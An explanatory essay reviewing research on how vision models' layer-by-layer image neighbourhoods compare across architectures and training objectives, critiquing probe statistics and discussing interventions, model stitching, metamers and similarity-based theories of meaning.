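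The teacher's influence grows with the size of the student, which affects comparisons between sizes. The depth rule held for all four sizes of DINOv3, but these are not independent examples because they share a teacher. Mahaut and Baroni's list of models may also contain an error. It gives the largest DINOv3 as having 1,136.5 million parameters, almost the same as the largest DINOv2, whereas Siméoni and colleagues describe transformers of 0.8 and 7 billion parameters but none in between.

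### ConvNeXt's irregular layers

ConvNeXt's neighbourhoods change irregularly from layer to layer, which is the clearest candidate for an effect of architecture. When Mahaut and Baroni used its middle layer to predict the others, the imbalance was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. In a pool of 10,000 images, an image's nearest neighbour in the middle layer therefore has an average rank of about 1,000 at layer 5, 1,500 at layer 6 and under 1,000 at layer 7.

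They measure the roughness of such a curve by the standard deviation of its steps. If a_l is the value at layer l,

$$\text{roughness} = \mathrm{SD}\,(a_{l+1}-a_l) .$$

A curve that rises by the same amount at every layer has a roughness of 0. ConvNeXt's roughness was always at least 0.1, while that of the other three models stayed below 0.05. The irregularity persisted at every sample size, so the number of images does not explain it.

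The point in each layer where the measurement took place is a more likely technical cause of ConvNeXt's one-layer changes in neighbourhoods than the transitions between its four stages. There are only three transitions, and each would normally change the neighbourhoods for good. ConvNeXt consists of residual blocks, and a representation taken inside a block, before the block's input is added back, can look very different from those before and after it. Mahaut and Baroni do not specify which points they used. Extreme values in a few coordinates at some layers could have the same effect, which one could check by capping them.

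### Five test images per class

To find out whether the jumps affect what a layer represents about objects, Mahaut and Baroni trained linear probes, each to decide whether an image belonged to a particular ImageNet class. They trained the probes on 90% of the ImageNet validation images and tested them on the other 10%.

In iGPT, the probe for bloodhounds improved fairly steadily with depth, with a roughness of 0.080. In ConvNeXt, the probe for pizza reached 100% accuracy early, fell to 50% for a few layers and then kept jumping back up to 50% or 100%, with a roughness of 0.395. Pizza was an extreme case, but ConvNeXt had many more rough curves than ViT or iGPT. Its best layer also differed from class to class. The researchers conclude that ConvNeXt alternates between layers that specialise in different subjects.

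The test sets are too small to support this conclusion. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so 10% is five images per class on average. The reported accuracy must depend heavily on these few images, because a probe that always answered "no" would be right for 99.9% of all the test images. If a probe recognises each image of its class with probability p, its measured accuracy on m images has a standard deviation of

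$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}} .$$

For p = 0.8 and m = 5, the standard error is 0.18. If the errors at adjacent layers were independent, they alone would give the steps between layers a standard deviation of 0.25, three times the roughness of the bloodhound curve.

Some classes may have had even fewer test images. If the researchers split the images at random without balancing the classes, about 78 of the 1,000 classes would have exactly two images in the test set. With two images, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which fits the description of the pizza curve. An extreme example picked from 1,000 classes is also likely to have very few test images.

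Noise cannot fully explain ConvNeXt's rough curves, because the other models were presumably tested on the same images and had smoother curves. If adjacent layers have similar representations, their probes tend to get the same images right and wrong, so the curve is smooth even with only five test images. The roughness therefore suggests that ConvNeXt's adjacent layers have different representations. The small test set exaggerates the difference, because each image that changes from right to wrong moves the accuracy by 20 percentage points.

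There is less evidence for specialised layers. Suppose a network had 36 layers, and the probe at each layer had a 0.8 probability of recognising any given image. About 12 layers would score 100% on five images by luck, and which layers did so would differ between classes. The classes would appear to have different best layers even though no layer was specialised.

When Mahaut and Baroni trained probes on three other image collections, ConvNeXt's accuracy rose smoothly with depth. They attribute this to the probes covering many classes at once, which could hide layers that are good at some classes and bad at others. But averaging over many classes also reduces noise, by a factor of ten for 100 classes with independent errors, so the smooth curves fit either explanation.

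Cross-validation would improve the test without new images. Dividing the 50 images of each class into ten parts and holding out a different part each time would give 50 test results per class instead of five, reducing the noise by a factor of about three. One could also find each class's best layer using half of the images and check whether it is still the best on the other half.

The irregular imbalances do not depend on these probes. They come from 10,000 images and remain to be explained whatever the probes show.

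### Is convolution the cause?

Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the irregularity might come from the locality of convolution, which combines only nearby values.

The paper's appendix shows that locality alone does not explain the irregularity. The DINOv3 version of the 198-million-parameter ConvNeXt changes much more smoothly from layer to layer than the classifier with the same architecture, though less smoothly than ViT and the DINOv2 and DINOv3 transformers. The convolutional models are therefore less smooth than the transformers under both kinds of training, but the difference is larger for the classifiers.

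The two networks classify photographs about equally well, so that ability does not account for this difference. Siméoni and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.6% for the large ConvNeXt classifier and 88.9% for the DINOv3 version on ImageNet photographs with corrected labels. On drawings and other renditions of objects, however, the classifier's accuracy is 58.4% and the DINOv3 version's is 81.3%. Training has thus changed how the same architecture handles unfamiliar images.

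It is unclear whether the layers are smoother because of the training objective, the much larger set of images or the transformer teacher. Another network, ConvNeXt V2, suggests that a transformer teacher is not necessary. It learned to fill in hidden parts of images without a teacher, and it is also smoother than the classifiers. However, its architecture includes an additional normalisation step, which could explain the smoothness instead.

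Mahaut and Baroni mention differences in the DINOv3 loss as another possibility. One such difference is Gram anchoring, a loss term that keeps the similarities between image patches stable during long training. Siméoni and colleagues used it to train the 7-billion-parameter teacher but left it out for the smaller transformers, and probably for the ConvNeXts too. If so, it could have affected the ConvNeXts only through the teacher.

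Model size also matters. The three smaller ConvNeXt classifiers, with 29, 89 and 198 million parameters, have jumps in imbalance of up to 0.9, far larger than those in the 350-million-parameter version. Each of their early and late layers resembles only the layer closest to it. Their middle layers form a wider block of similar layers that differs greatly from the first ten and the last ten. All four sizes use local filters and were trained to classify images, so neither locality nor the training objective explains why the jumps are so much larger in the smaller models.

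To isolate the effect of the objective, one would have to train the same ConvNeXt on the same images, once with labels and once with a ConvNeXt teacher. Repeating each run from several random initialisations would show how much roughness varies between networks that differ only in their starting weights.

### Transformers and ResNets trained on the same images

An older paper, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture. Most of its ViTs and ResNets were trained to classify images from JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, so both architectures had the same objective and data. The paper uses CKA to compare all layers within and between the networks.

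Within a ViT, early and late layers were fairly similar, whereas a ResNet's layers fell into distinct stages. The lower half of the ResNet, about 60 layers, resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT. The rest of the ResNet resembled the next third of the ViT, and the ViT's last third was not very similar to any part of the ResNet. In most of Mahaut and Baroni's pairs, by contrast, layers matched best at the same relative depth. ConvNeXt's transformer-like features and the use of CKA instead of nearest neighbours could each help explain the discrepancy.

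The researchers traced part of the difference to attention over long distances. Each attention layer has several heads, which combine information from different parts of the image. In ViT's lowest layers, some heads attend mostly to nearby patches and others to the whole image. The researchers grouped the first block's heads from most local to most global and compared each group's output with that of early ResNet layers. The more global the heads were, the less their output resembled the ResNet's. The heads all came from one trained network, so differences in training data or objective cannot explain this trend.

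Architecture and type of objective do not fully determine this behaviour, because the same ViT can process images differently when it is trained on less data. When the two larger ViTs were trained on ImageNet alone, their lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and the networks performed much worse. In ViTs trained on only 3% of JFT-300M, the lower layers were already very similar to those of a network trained on the full dataset, but the higher layers needed much more data. In the two-by-two comparison, the change from ImageNet to 1.7 billion images may therefore matter most in the late layers.

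Another apparent effect of attention depended on how the model classifies images. In ViT's final block, most patch vectors were most similar to the patch at the same position in the original image, while the vectors at the end of a ResNet were much less tied to particular positions. But the standard ViT classifies an image from its class token, whereas a ResNet uses an average over all positions. When the researchers trained a ViT to use an average as well, its patch vectors also became much less tied to their positions. ViT and ConvNeXt may differ in the same way, since ConvNeXt has no class token.

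### Consistency across image collections

Studies of many models can compare architectures and objectives more broadly, but they usually cover only a layer near the end. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections. They calculated the CKA of every pair of models on each collection, then correlated these values between collections. The average correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean that the pairs that are relatively similar on photographs of flowers, for instance, are also relatively similar on medical images.

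The correlation was highest among self-supervised models, which learn without class labels or captions, and lowest between classifiers and models trained on images with text. Transformers and convolutional networks did not differ significantly, and model size had only a small effect.

The title refers to consistency, which is different from similarity. Models trained with text had the most similar representations, more similar than those of self-supervised models, but their similarities were less consistent. Part of this may be a statistical effect. Suppose the CKA of each pair consists of a stable part, with standard deviation s across pairs, and a part that changes with the image collection, with standard deviation e. The expected correlation between two collections is then

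$$\rho = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2} .$$

With e = 0.05, it is 0.90 for s = 0.15 but only 0.50 for s = 0.05. A varied group of models thus gets a higher score than a uniform group, even if the similarity of each pair changes by the same amount between collections in both groups. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that the self-supervised models' very diverse training tasks may be one reason for their high consistency.

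Models with different objectives also tended to be trained on different data. All the models trained on ImageNet-21K were classifiers, and only models trained with text used the largest datasets. The result is therefore stronger evidence for a combined effect of objective and data than for an effect of the objective alone.

### How often a model's dimensions recur

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to vary one factor at a time. They gave 22,248 pictures of objects to 162 models and took the representations from the second-to-last layer. For each model, they reduced the table of similarities between images to 50 dimensions. Each image has a value of zero or more on every dimension. One dimension might have high values for animals, another for red things. They matched the dimensions of every pair of models one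 to one. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in the other models, corrected for chance. A model's universality is the average over its 50 dimensions.

The table shows their main comparisons. The effect size ω² estimates the share of the variation in universality associated with the factor, and g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

| What varied | Models | Effect size | Corrected p-value |
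|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet-1k classifiers | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Visual task | 23 ResNet-50s | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other training without labels | 10 ResNet-50s | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| Training with or without captions | 9 ViTs | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21K | 12 models | g = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality, but their numbers are compatible with a considerable effect of the training objective. The three comparisons of objectives have large estimated effects, and the two that are not statistically significant include only nine or ten models. The significant comparison covers ResNet-50s trained on tasks such as recognising objects, estimating depth or removing noise. Tasks that involve recognising objects or scenes gave the most universal dimensions, but all the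 networks in this comparison had low scores, with group averages from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 models.

Universality also measures how typical a model is, not which models it resembles. Suppose there were 50 convolutional networks and 50 transformers, and all the models in a group had the same dimensions but shared none with the other group. Every model would then match 49 of the other 99, so both groups would have a universality of 0.49. Comparing their universality would show no effect of architecture, even though architecture completely determined which dimensions a model had. The real set had 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, so a complete split would have given the convolutional networks about twice the universality of the transformers. The results make a complete split unlikely, but a partial one could go unnoticed.

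### Grouping models by similarity

In *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) examined which of 35 vision models resemble each other. They combined seven similarity scores into one and used it to group the models. All the models were trained on ImageNet-1k, so training objective and training data don't overlap as they did in Ciernik and colleagues' comparison.

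ResNet classifiers and ViT classifiers formed separate groups. ResNets trained without labels were closer to ViTs trained without labels than to ResNet classifiers, so in this case the objective mattered more than the architecture. ConvNeXt classifiers, however, were in the same group as masked autoencoders, which are transformers trained to fill in hidden patches.

The paper describes all self-supervised models as one group, but the group excludes masked autoencoders, which also learn without labels. Its members include MoCo and DINO, which learn by comparing altered views of an image. Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden patches, which apparently leads to a different representation. "Self-supervised" is therefore too broad a category for a two-by-two design, as the contrast between DINOv2 and iGPT also suggests.

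The groups depend on the method used to find them. RSA alone mainly divided convolutional networks from transformers, and the division was blurred. The combined score separated the model families much more sharply, with a d′ of 11.84 compared with 3.95 for RSA. Part of this increase probably comes from the method itself, which raises the similarity between models that resemble the same other models and so makes any existing groups more distinct.

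### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ widely on how much architecture matters, partly because they compare different layers. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* found its clearest differences by comparing whole networks. The three larger studies rely mainly on a layer near the output, where models that do similar tasks may have become more alike. They therefore cannot rule out that architecture affects the middle layers, where an effect would matter most for whether models share processing steps.

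The choice of models also affects the result. Ciernik and colleagues saw no obvious grouping by architecture among models that varied widely in objective and data, but such variation can hide an effect of architecture. Wu and colleagues kept the data fixed in their typology, which makes differences between architectures easier to see.

Differences between the scores explain much of the remaining disagreement. Mahner and colleagues found almost no relation between how universal a dimension is and how much it contributes to a model's table of similarities. Dimensions specific to one model affect the table as much as those that recur in many models. Scores that use the whole table, such as RSA and CKA, can therefore separate model families even if those families share many universal dimensions.

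The choice of test images also affects how similar models appear. On collections with a single subject, such as flowers, Ciernik and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy also had similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. They suggest that varied photographs offer more ways to recognise an object, for instance from its surroundings. A study that used only flowers could therefore conclude that good models converge whatever their architecture or objective, even if the same models differed widely on ImageNet.

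## Testing whether the model uses its neighbourhoods

A neighbour list shows which images a layer represents similarly, but not which operation made them similar or which of their differences later layers use. For example, neighbours in DINOv2's late layers often share colours, but erasing colour from those layers might hardly affect what the model can do. To find out whether the model uses a shared feature, a researcher has to train another model on the representations, or change them and observe the output.

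### Different operations, same neighbours

Suppose a pool contains pictures of four discs with diameters 1, 2, 4 and 7, and brightness 10, 20, 40 and 70. Layer A outputs ten times the diameter, and layer B outputs the brightness. Both layers represent the discs as 10, 20, 40 and 70, so they produce identical distances and neighbour lists. Adding a small bright disc, with diameter 1 and brightness 70, would reveal the difference, because A would place it with the smallest disc and B with the largest.

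Testing a model on new images doesn't always reveal how a layer computes its output, because two layers can use different steps and still give the same result for every possible image. For example, one layer could find the absolute value of a number x by taking the larger of x and −x, and another by squaring x and taking the square root.

Two networks can also have different neighbours but the same output. Take a network with two linear layers, W₁ and W₂. For any invertible matrix M,

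$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1)\,x .$$

If two consecutive linear layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂, replacing them with MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, leaves the output the same for every image. But if M stretches some directions more than others, an image's nearest neighbours in the activations between the two layers can change.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Each step produces an encrypted result that, once decrypted, matches the corresponding step of the ordinary calculation. A good encryption scheme hides any similarity between the original data, so neighbour lists would look random even though the calculation is completely systematic. Neural networks have no known reason to hide their representations in this way, but the example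 shows that a systematic calculation does not require meaningful neighbours.

### A decisive feature that neighbours miss

In the next example, a layer represents each image by two numbers. The first is the brightness of the background, which runs from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 10 across a pool of 101 images. The second is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and the animals are distributed at random. The next layer uses only the second number, so the model always classifies the animal correctly.

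An image in the middle of the brightness range has ten nearest neighbours, five darker and five brighter. The fifth on each side is at a distance of 50 if it shows the same animal and 50.01 if it doesn't, while the sixth is at least 60 away. The animal therefore doesn't affect which images are in the list, and about half of them show a different animal. If the second number, which encodes the animal, were deleted, every list would contain the same images, but the model could only guess the animal.

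The animal accounts for about three millionths of the variance in this layer. If the pool were enlarged to a million images spread over the same range, they would be only 0.001 apart, and an image's ten nearest neighbours would all show the same animal. This works only because the backgrounds vary in a single way. If they varied in m independent ways, bringing the neighbours ten times closer would take about 10^m times as many images, which is impossible in practice for m = 20.

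Trained networks show a milder version of this effect. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small fully connected network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The network had to output an easy feature, the value of one entry, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. It learned to output both perfectly on new data, but in its second-to-last layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A difference in the easy feature therefore adds about ten times as much to the squared distance between two lists in that layer as a difference in the hard one.

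They also drew maps of this layer with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbours together. The hard feature was somewhat visible in the maps when the network had learned only one easy feature, but difficult to find when it had learned many.

Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image. At the layer that averages over all positions, colour explained the most variance in networks without residual connections, while shape explained the most in ResNets, even though both kinds of network learned colour most easily. An image's nearest neighbours would therefore probably share its colour in the networks without residual connections and its shape in ResNets, although both kinds of network report both properties. Architecture alone doesn't determine this pattern, because when each image had three objects and the questions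 were different, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

One cause is the order of learning. When the researchers trained the small network on the hard feature first, the gap between the two features narrowed. A feature's frequency also matters. One present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. Two networks that behave the same way can therefore have different neighbours because they learned the features in a different order or because the features were more common in one network's training data.

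These differences can mislead comparisons between models. In an experiment with RSA, a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not even look particularly similar to each other. The experiment did not include neighbour overlap, which also depends on distances and could have the same problem.

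The dominant features can still be relevant. In the small network, the easy feature determined one of the two outputs. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a study by Fel and others of ResNets trained on ImageNet, in which simpler features tended to matter more to the networks' decisions, though complex ones still played a role. If a layer groups images strongly by some property, that is some evidence that the model uses the property, but a lack of grouping is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

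### What linear probes can read

A linear probe can find features that have little effect on distances, because it learns a weight for every number in the representation. In the cat and dog example, it would give brightness a weight of zero and identify the animal from the second number with perfect accuracy, while predictions from nearest neighbours would be no better than chance.

In real models, the difference between what a probe can read and how the neighbours are grouped is less extreme. Valeriani and colleagues found that in the largest iGPT, at most 35% of an image's neighbours belong to its own class, in a pool with 300 ImageNet classes. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the model, reported that a linear probe picked the correct class from 1,000 ImageNet classes for about 60% of images at 32×32 pixels and 65% at 48×48. The two measures are not directly comparable, because the probe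 was trained on labelled examples and the neighbour search was not. Still, a probe can read the classes much more easily than the neighbour lists suggest.

Mahaut and Baroni also trained probes on three other collections, which show whether this kind of information is available for unfamiliar images too. These were CIFAR-100 (small pictures of objects), Food-101 (dishes) and STL-10 (a benchmark for learning without labels, from which they used only the labelled test images). The probes predicted classes from iGPT best about halfway through the network, roughly where its neighbours most often share low-level properties.

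Semantic coherence also peaked there, so the probe and neighbour results match on where iGPT represents objects best, but they differ on how prominent the objects are. The single-class ConvNeXt probes are too noisy for a similar comparison because their test sets are tiny.

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information or never learned to represent it. Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network, because its random layers passed the feature on. Comparing a probe's accuracy on the trained model with its accuracy on an untrained copy shows how much training added. Interventions are needed to test whether later layers rely on the information.

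### Removing or swapping layers

In a model with residual connections, each layer adds f(h) to its input h. Researchers can remove a layer by setting f(h) to zero, which passes h on unchanged. They then run the model on test images and compare its accuracy with that of the complete model.

Mahaut and Baroni mention work by Nguyen and others, who found that removing layers from a block of very similar layers had very little effect on performance. The same experiment could be tried on iGPT. If its layers are as redundant as their low imbalances suggest, removing several should do little damage. But removing them could also do a lot of damage. In the example with the cats and dogs, the layer that added the second number left every neighbour list the same, but removing it would reduce the model to guessing.

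Swapping two layers tests whether their order matters. If the first adds f₁ and the second adds f₂, the result is

$$h + f_1(h) + f_2\big(h + f_1(h)\big) .$$

If neither layer's contribution depends on what the other adds, swapping the two layers leaves their sum unchanged. A swap that doesn't change the output is therefore evidence that the layers work in parallel, even though one comes after the other. This matters when testing whether models share processing steps, because two models could apply such layers in opposite orders and have different intermediate neighbours while following essentially the same procedure.

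A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the later layers may depend on the missing information or may fail because their input has an unfamiliar scale. To distinguish these, the researcher can replace f(h) with its average over many images instead of with zero. This removes what the layer adds about the individual image but keeps the typical size and direction of its contribution.

### Removing a direction

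Removing a whole layer affects many properties at once. A more precise intervention changes one direction in the representation, such as the direction from typical cold images to typical warm ones. The researcher takes the average representation of each group, subtracts one from the other and scales the result to length one. If u is this direction, and the representations have been centred on the pool's average, then

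$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

removes every difference between images along u. Adding a multiple of u moves an image towards the warm group instead. The later layers then run as usual, and the researcher records how the output changes. Removing a random direction with the same variance provides a comparison, since a large disturbance in any direction might affect the output.

Lampinen and colleagues used the second method on their small network. Adding or subtracting enough of the easy feature's direction changed the network's answer about that feature for every input, without changing any answer about the hard feature. The hard feature's direction likewise changed every answer about the hard feature and none about the easy one, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed smaller changes because its two groups were closer together. So the direction in which a small change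 most affects the output can be one that hardly affects the neighbours.

They also tried keeping only the directions with the most variance. With two of these, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four. When they instead removed the directions with the most variance, the hard feature was more robust than the easy one.

Kauffmann and colleagues ran a similar test on a vision model, CLIP, by removing its text-sensitive parts. Accuracy on images of trucks with an added logo recovered, which is evidence that those parts had caused the errors. BiLRP had only estimated how much the logo contributed to similarity.

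DINOv2 does not name classes, so before testing whether it uses colour, one has to choose an output, such as a classifier trained on its last layer. The result could differ between a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds and one that distinguishes ripe from unripe fruit.

Interventions can also miss relevant features and mechanisms. Lampinen and colleagues note in *Representation biases* that researchers usually choose a direction to intervene on using clustering, regression or a similar tool, so features that these tools miss go untested. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same output, making the tested mechanism look like the only one.

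### Joining two models

Model stitching tests whether one model can work with another's representations. The researcher connects the first layers of model A, which Smith and colleagues call the sender, to the last layers of model B, the receiver, through a small trainable map called the stitch. The researcher then trains only the stitch, usually on labelled images. If the combined model is at least as accurate on test images as B alone, the two models count as compatible at that point.

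For convolutional networks, the stitch is often a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image. This keeps the stitch from solving the task by itself. *Model Stitching* extends the method to layers of different shapes, which is necessary for comparing different architectures.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error of a stitched model from kernel alignment, the kind of similarity that CKA measures. Sufficiently similar representations should therefore work well when stitched together. However, two models can be stitched successfully without representing the same information.

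In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show how badly that reverse inference can fail. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and in one version of the data each digit always had the same background colour. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on other versions, including one network that could use only the digit's shape, because the colours were random, and another that could use only the colour. When they stitched the colour network to the shape network, the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone at all five points they tested.

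The colour network might still have passed on information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used plain coloured images with no digits. They stitched a network trained on these to one trained on grey digits, and used the plain images to train and test the stitch. The grey-digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the stitched network was 100% accurate at every point. Stitching worked even with random noise, as long as the noise formed ten clusters.

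The reason is easiest to see with one vector per image. Suppose the ten classes form ten tight clusters in A, with centres m₁ to m₁₀ that are linearly independent. For each class c, choose a representation t_c that B's later layers assign to that class. There is then always a matrix W with

$$W m_c = t_c \quad\text{for } c = 1,\dots,10 .$$

The stitch can learn this matrix whether the clusters come from shapes, colours or noise, so its success shows that the classes are separate in A but not what separates them. Neighbour lists have the same weakness if shape and colour always occur together in the pool, but a pool of digits with random colours would show whether neighbours match by shape or colour.

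Stitching is also a poor guide to whether two layers are at the same stage. Smith and colleagues report that Hernandez and others achieved high accuracy even when they connected late layers of one network to much earlier layers of another.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg respond to this problem with a stricter test, which they revised in June 2026, in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025). They start with random noise and adjust its pixels until A represents it at the stitching point almost exactly as it represents a real training image. They train the stitch on these artificial images, using what B itself computes for each one as the target, and test it on ordinary images.

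Suppose A uses colour and B uses shape. An artificial image that A represents like a red zero has to be reddish, but it need not contain a zero. B may give a different output for it than for a red zero, so the stitch learns to map A's representation of a red zero to the wrong output and then fails on real images. If both models used shape, the artificial image would be more likely to keep the features that B uses. The training targets have to come from B for the test to reveal this difference. With the original labels, training the stitch on the artificial images would have nearly the same effect as training it on the real ones, because A represents them almost identically.

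In experiments with ResNet-18, Athanasiadis and colleagues found that this method distinguished models that used different cues, even though ordinary stitching had made them look alike. They also found that ordinary networks were less similar than earlier work had suggested to networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations (small changes to an image designed to cause errors). They acknowledge that there is no objective measure of the right answer, so they judge the method by whether its results fit expectations when the models' cues are known.

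### Images that one model treats as the same

The artificial images in that test are closely related to model metamers, which are different images that produce almost the same representation in a model. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for many models and layers by starting from a noise image and changing its pixels step by step to bring its representation closer to that of a natural image. They accepted a metamer only if its representation matched the natural image's far more closely than those of two random images match each other, and if the model assigned the metamer and the natural image to the same class.

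Metamers are different images that have the same representation at a given layer. If no connection bypasses that layer, every later layer also represents them identically, so the rest of the model cannot be using the differences between them. If a metamer of a goose looks like noise, the later layers don't need whatever makes the goose recognisable to a person.

Feather and colleagues asked people to sort natural images and metamers into 16 categories. They tested metamers from ten classifiers with different architectures and training data. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages and were near chance for the last ones, while the models recognised the metamers as easily as the natural images. Models trained without labels gave similar results. Metamers from models trained on adversarial perturbations were easier for people to recognise, but still harder than natural images.

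Other networks also generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of vision models, metamers that were difficult for people to recognise also tended to be difficult for other models. Much of what a late stage ignores therefore seems to be specific to the model.

Two models could have identical neighbours for every photograph in a pool and still calculate different functions, because photographs are only a small part of all possible images. For example, if the researcher added a metamer of a goose to the pool, it would normally be the goose's nearest neighbour at the matched layer of the model it was generated for, but could be far from the goose in another model.

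How strange metamers look depends partly on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search for images as different as possible from the original. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised the resulting images far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the new images differed more from the originals. So a layer can treat both recognisable and unrecognisable images as equivalent to the same photograph. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample all metamers evenly.

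*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers matched to a single network's late layers remained unrecognisable, but that matching several convolutional networks at once could produce natural-looking, recognisable images. This fits the view that models share some invariances but not others.

### Same behaviour, different parts

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and others hypothesize more broadly that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" and "entangled" representations. A fractured representation spreads what should be one function over several redundant pieces. In an entangled one, functions that should be independent affect each other.

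For example, a network might recognise geese on grass with one set of features and geese on water with another. If both sets led to the same representation at a late layer, the neighbours there would all be geese and the network would seem to have a single concept of a goose. If changing the first set of features then made the network fail only for geese on grass, that would reveal the division. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem similarly, as representations that are equivalent on observed data but differ when someone intervenes.

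*Back into Plato's Cave* cites Kumar et al. and Smith et al. as evidence that models can behave compatibly without sharing an internal structure. The stitching results are direct evidence of this in vision classifiers. Kumar et al.'s claim about training in general is still a hypothesis, and separate tests are needed to show how far it applies to models such as ViT or DINOv2.

### What each test supports

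The tests support different claims, even when they concern the same layer.

| Test and result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Neighbours share a colour more often than in a matched comparison | Colour, or something that varies with it, has a large effect on distances at this layer |
| A linear probe can read colour | The layer contains information about colour that a simple classifier can use |
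| Removing the colour direction changes the output more than removing a comparable random one | The chosen output depends on that direction for the tested images |
| Removing a layer lowers accuracy, even with an average in its place | Later layers need what this layer adds about individual images |
| Swapping two layers has no effect | For the tested images, the output does not depend on their order |
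| A stitched model is as accurate as the receiver | A simple map can make one model's representations sufficient for the other's task |
| The stitch also works after training on artificial images that the sender represents alike | The models probably rely on similar cues as well |
| A metamer of one model is unrecognisable to another | The first model ignores differences at this layer that affect the second |

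Mahaut and Baroni used neighbours and probes, so their results support claims of the first two kinds. They show that several models arrange photographs similarly at similar depths and that classes become easier to read. Researchers would have to change the corresponding property in two of these models and find the same effect on a comparable output to claim that both also use the same intermediate step.

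## Whether neighbourhoods explain how a model builds meaning

According to Mahaut and Baroni, separating the shared part of visual processing from the model-specific part "improves understanding of meaning construction". They don't define meaning, and the phrase could refer to several things. For the photograph of geese on grass, we could ask at what depth its nearest neighbours become other photographs of geese, which operations bring those photographs together, or what makes the resulting list of numbers represent geese rather than lawns or nothing.

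Neighbour lists give direct evidence of when a model groups images by category, because they record how it arranges images after each layer. The timing depends on which categories the researcher examines. ResNet152, for example, separates animals from artefacts by layer 97 but groups images by individual class only after layer 142.

Neighbour lists are weaker evidence about process. They can rule out some accounts, such as one in which ResNet152 finishes grouping images by class in its first half, but different operations can produce the same lists. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues examined this problem for RSA. They show that comparisons of deep networks with primate vision may have given contradictory results because researchers wrongly inferred mechanism from similarity.

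The philosophers Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, add that the role of a pattern of activity depends on what it is connected to. Suppose a pattern in a small brain makes the animal flee. If the same neurons, connected to each other in the same way, were part of a larger brain, the pattern might not cause flight or have any function. Similarly, two vision models could arrange images identically at a middle layer while their later layers use that arrangement differently.

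The question about content is older than neural networks, and some of the answers to it are based on similarity.

### The case for similarity

The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that the relations between representations resemble the relations between the things they represent. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. On a more traditional view, each representation itself resembles what it represents, so the representation of a tomato is somehow red and round. Shepard's proposal can also apply to lists of numbers, which have no colour or shape.

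Edelman (1995) argued in *How Representation Works Is More Important Than What Representations Are* that a theory of representation is incomplete until it explains the link between representations and the world. He later built his own theory on Shepard's idea, proposing that a visual system has modules that each respond most strongly to one familiar shape and more weakly to shapes that differ more from it. A sheep might produce strong responses from the modules for cows and dogs and a weak one from the module for geese. Together, these responses locate the sheep among the familiar shapes, much as the distances to a few landmarks locate a hiker. The system can therefore represent a shape it has never seen.

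Similarity also affects what an animal or a model does next. *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, 2025) gives the example of a bird stung by a bumblebee. No two bumblebees look exactly the same, so the bird can avoid the next one only if it treats similar insects alike. If meaning has to do with how a system applies what it has learned to new cases, the arrangement of its representations is a natural place to look for it.

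The philosopher Paul Churchland extended this approach to concepts in general in his theory of state-space semantics. As Fodor and Lepore describe it, each concept is a region in a space whose dimensions are properties, and concepts with similar meanings are close together. One of Churchland's examples is a space for faces. His illustration has three dimensions, but he thinks the real space probably has at least twenty. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list findings that the theory would explain: people largely agree on which things are similar, recognise a word faster after a related word, and find some members of a category more typical than others.

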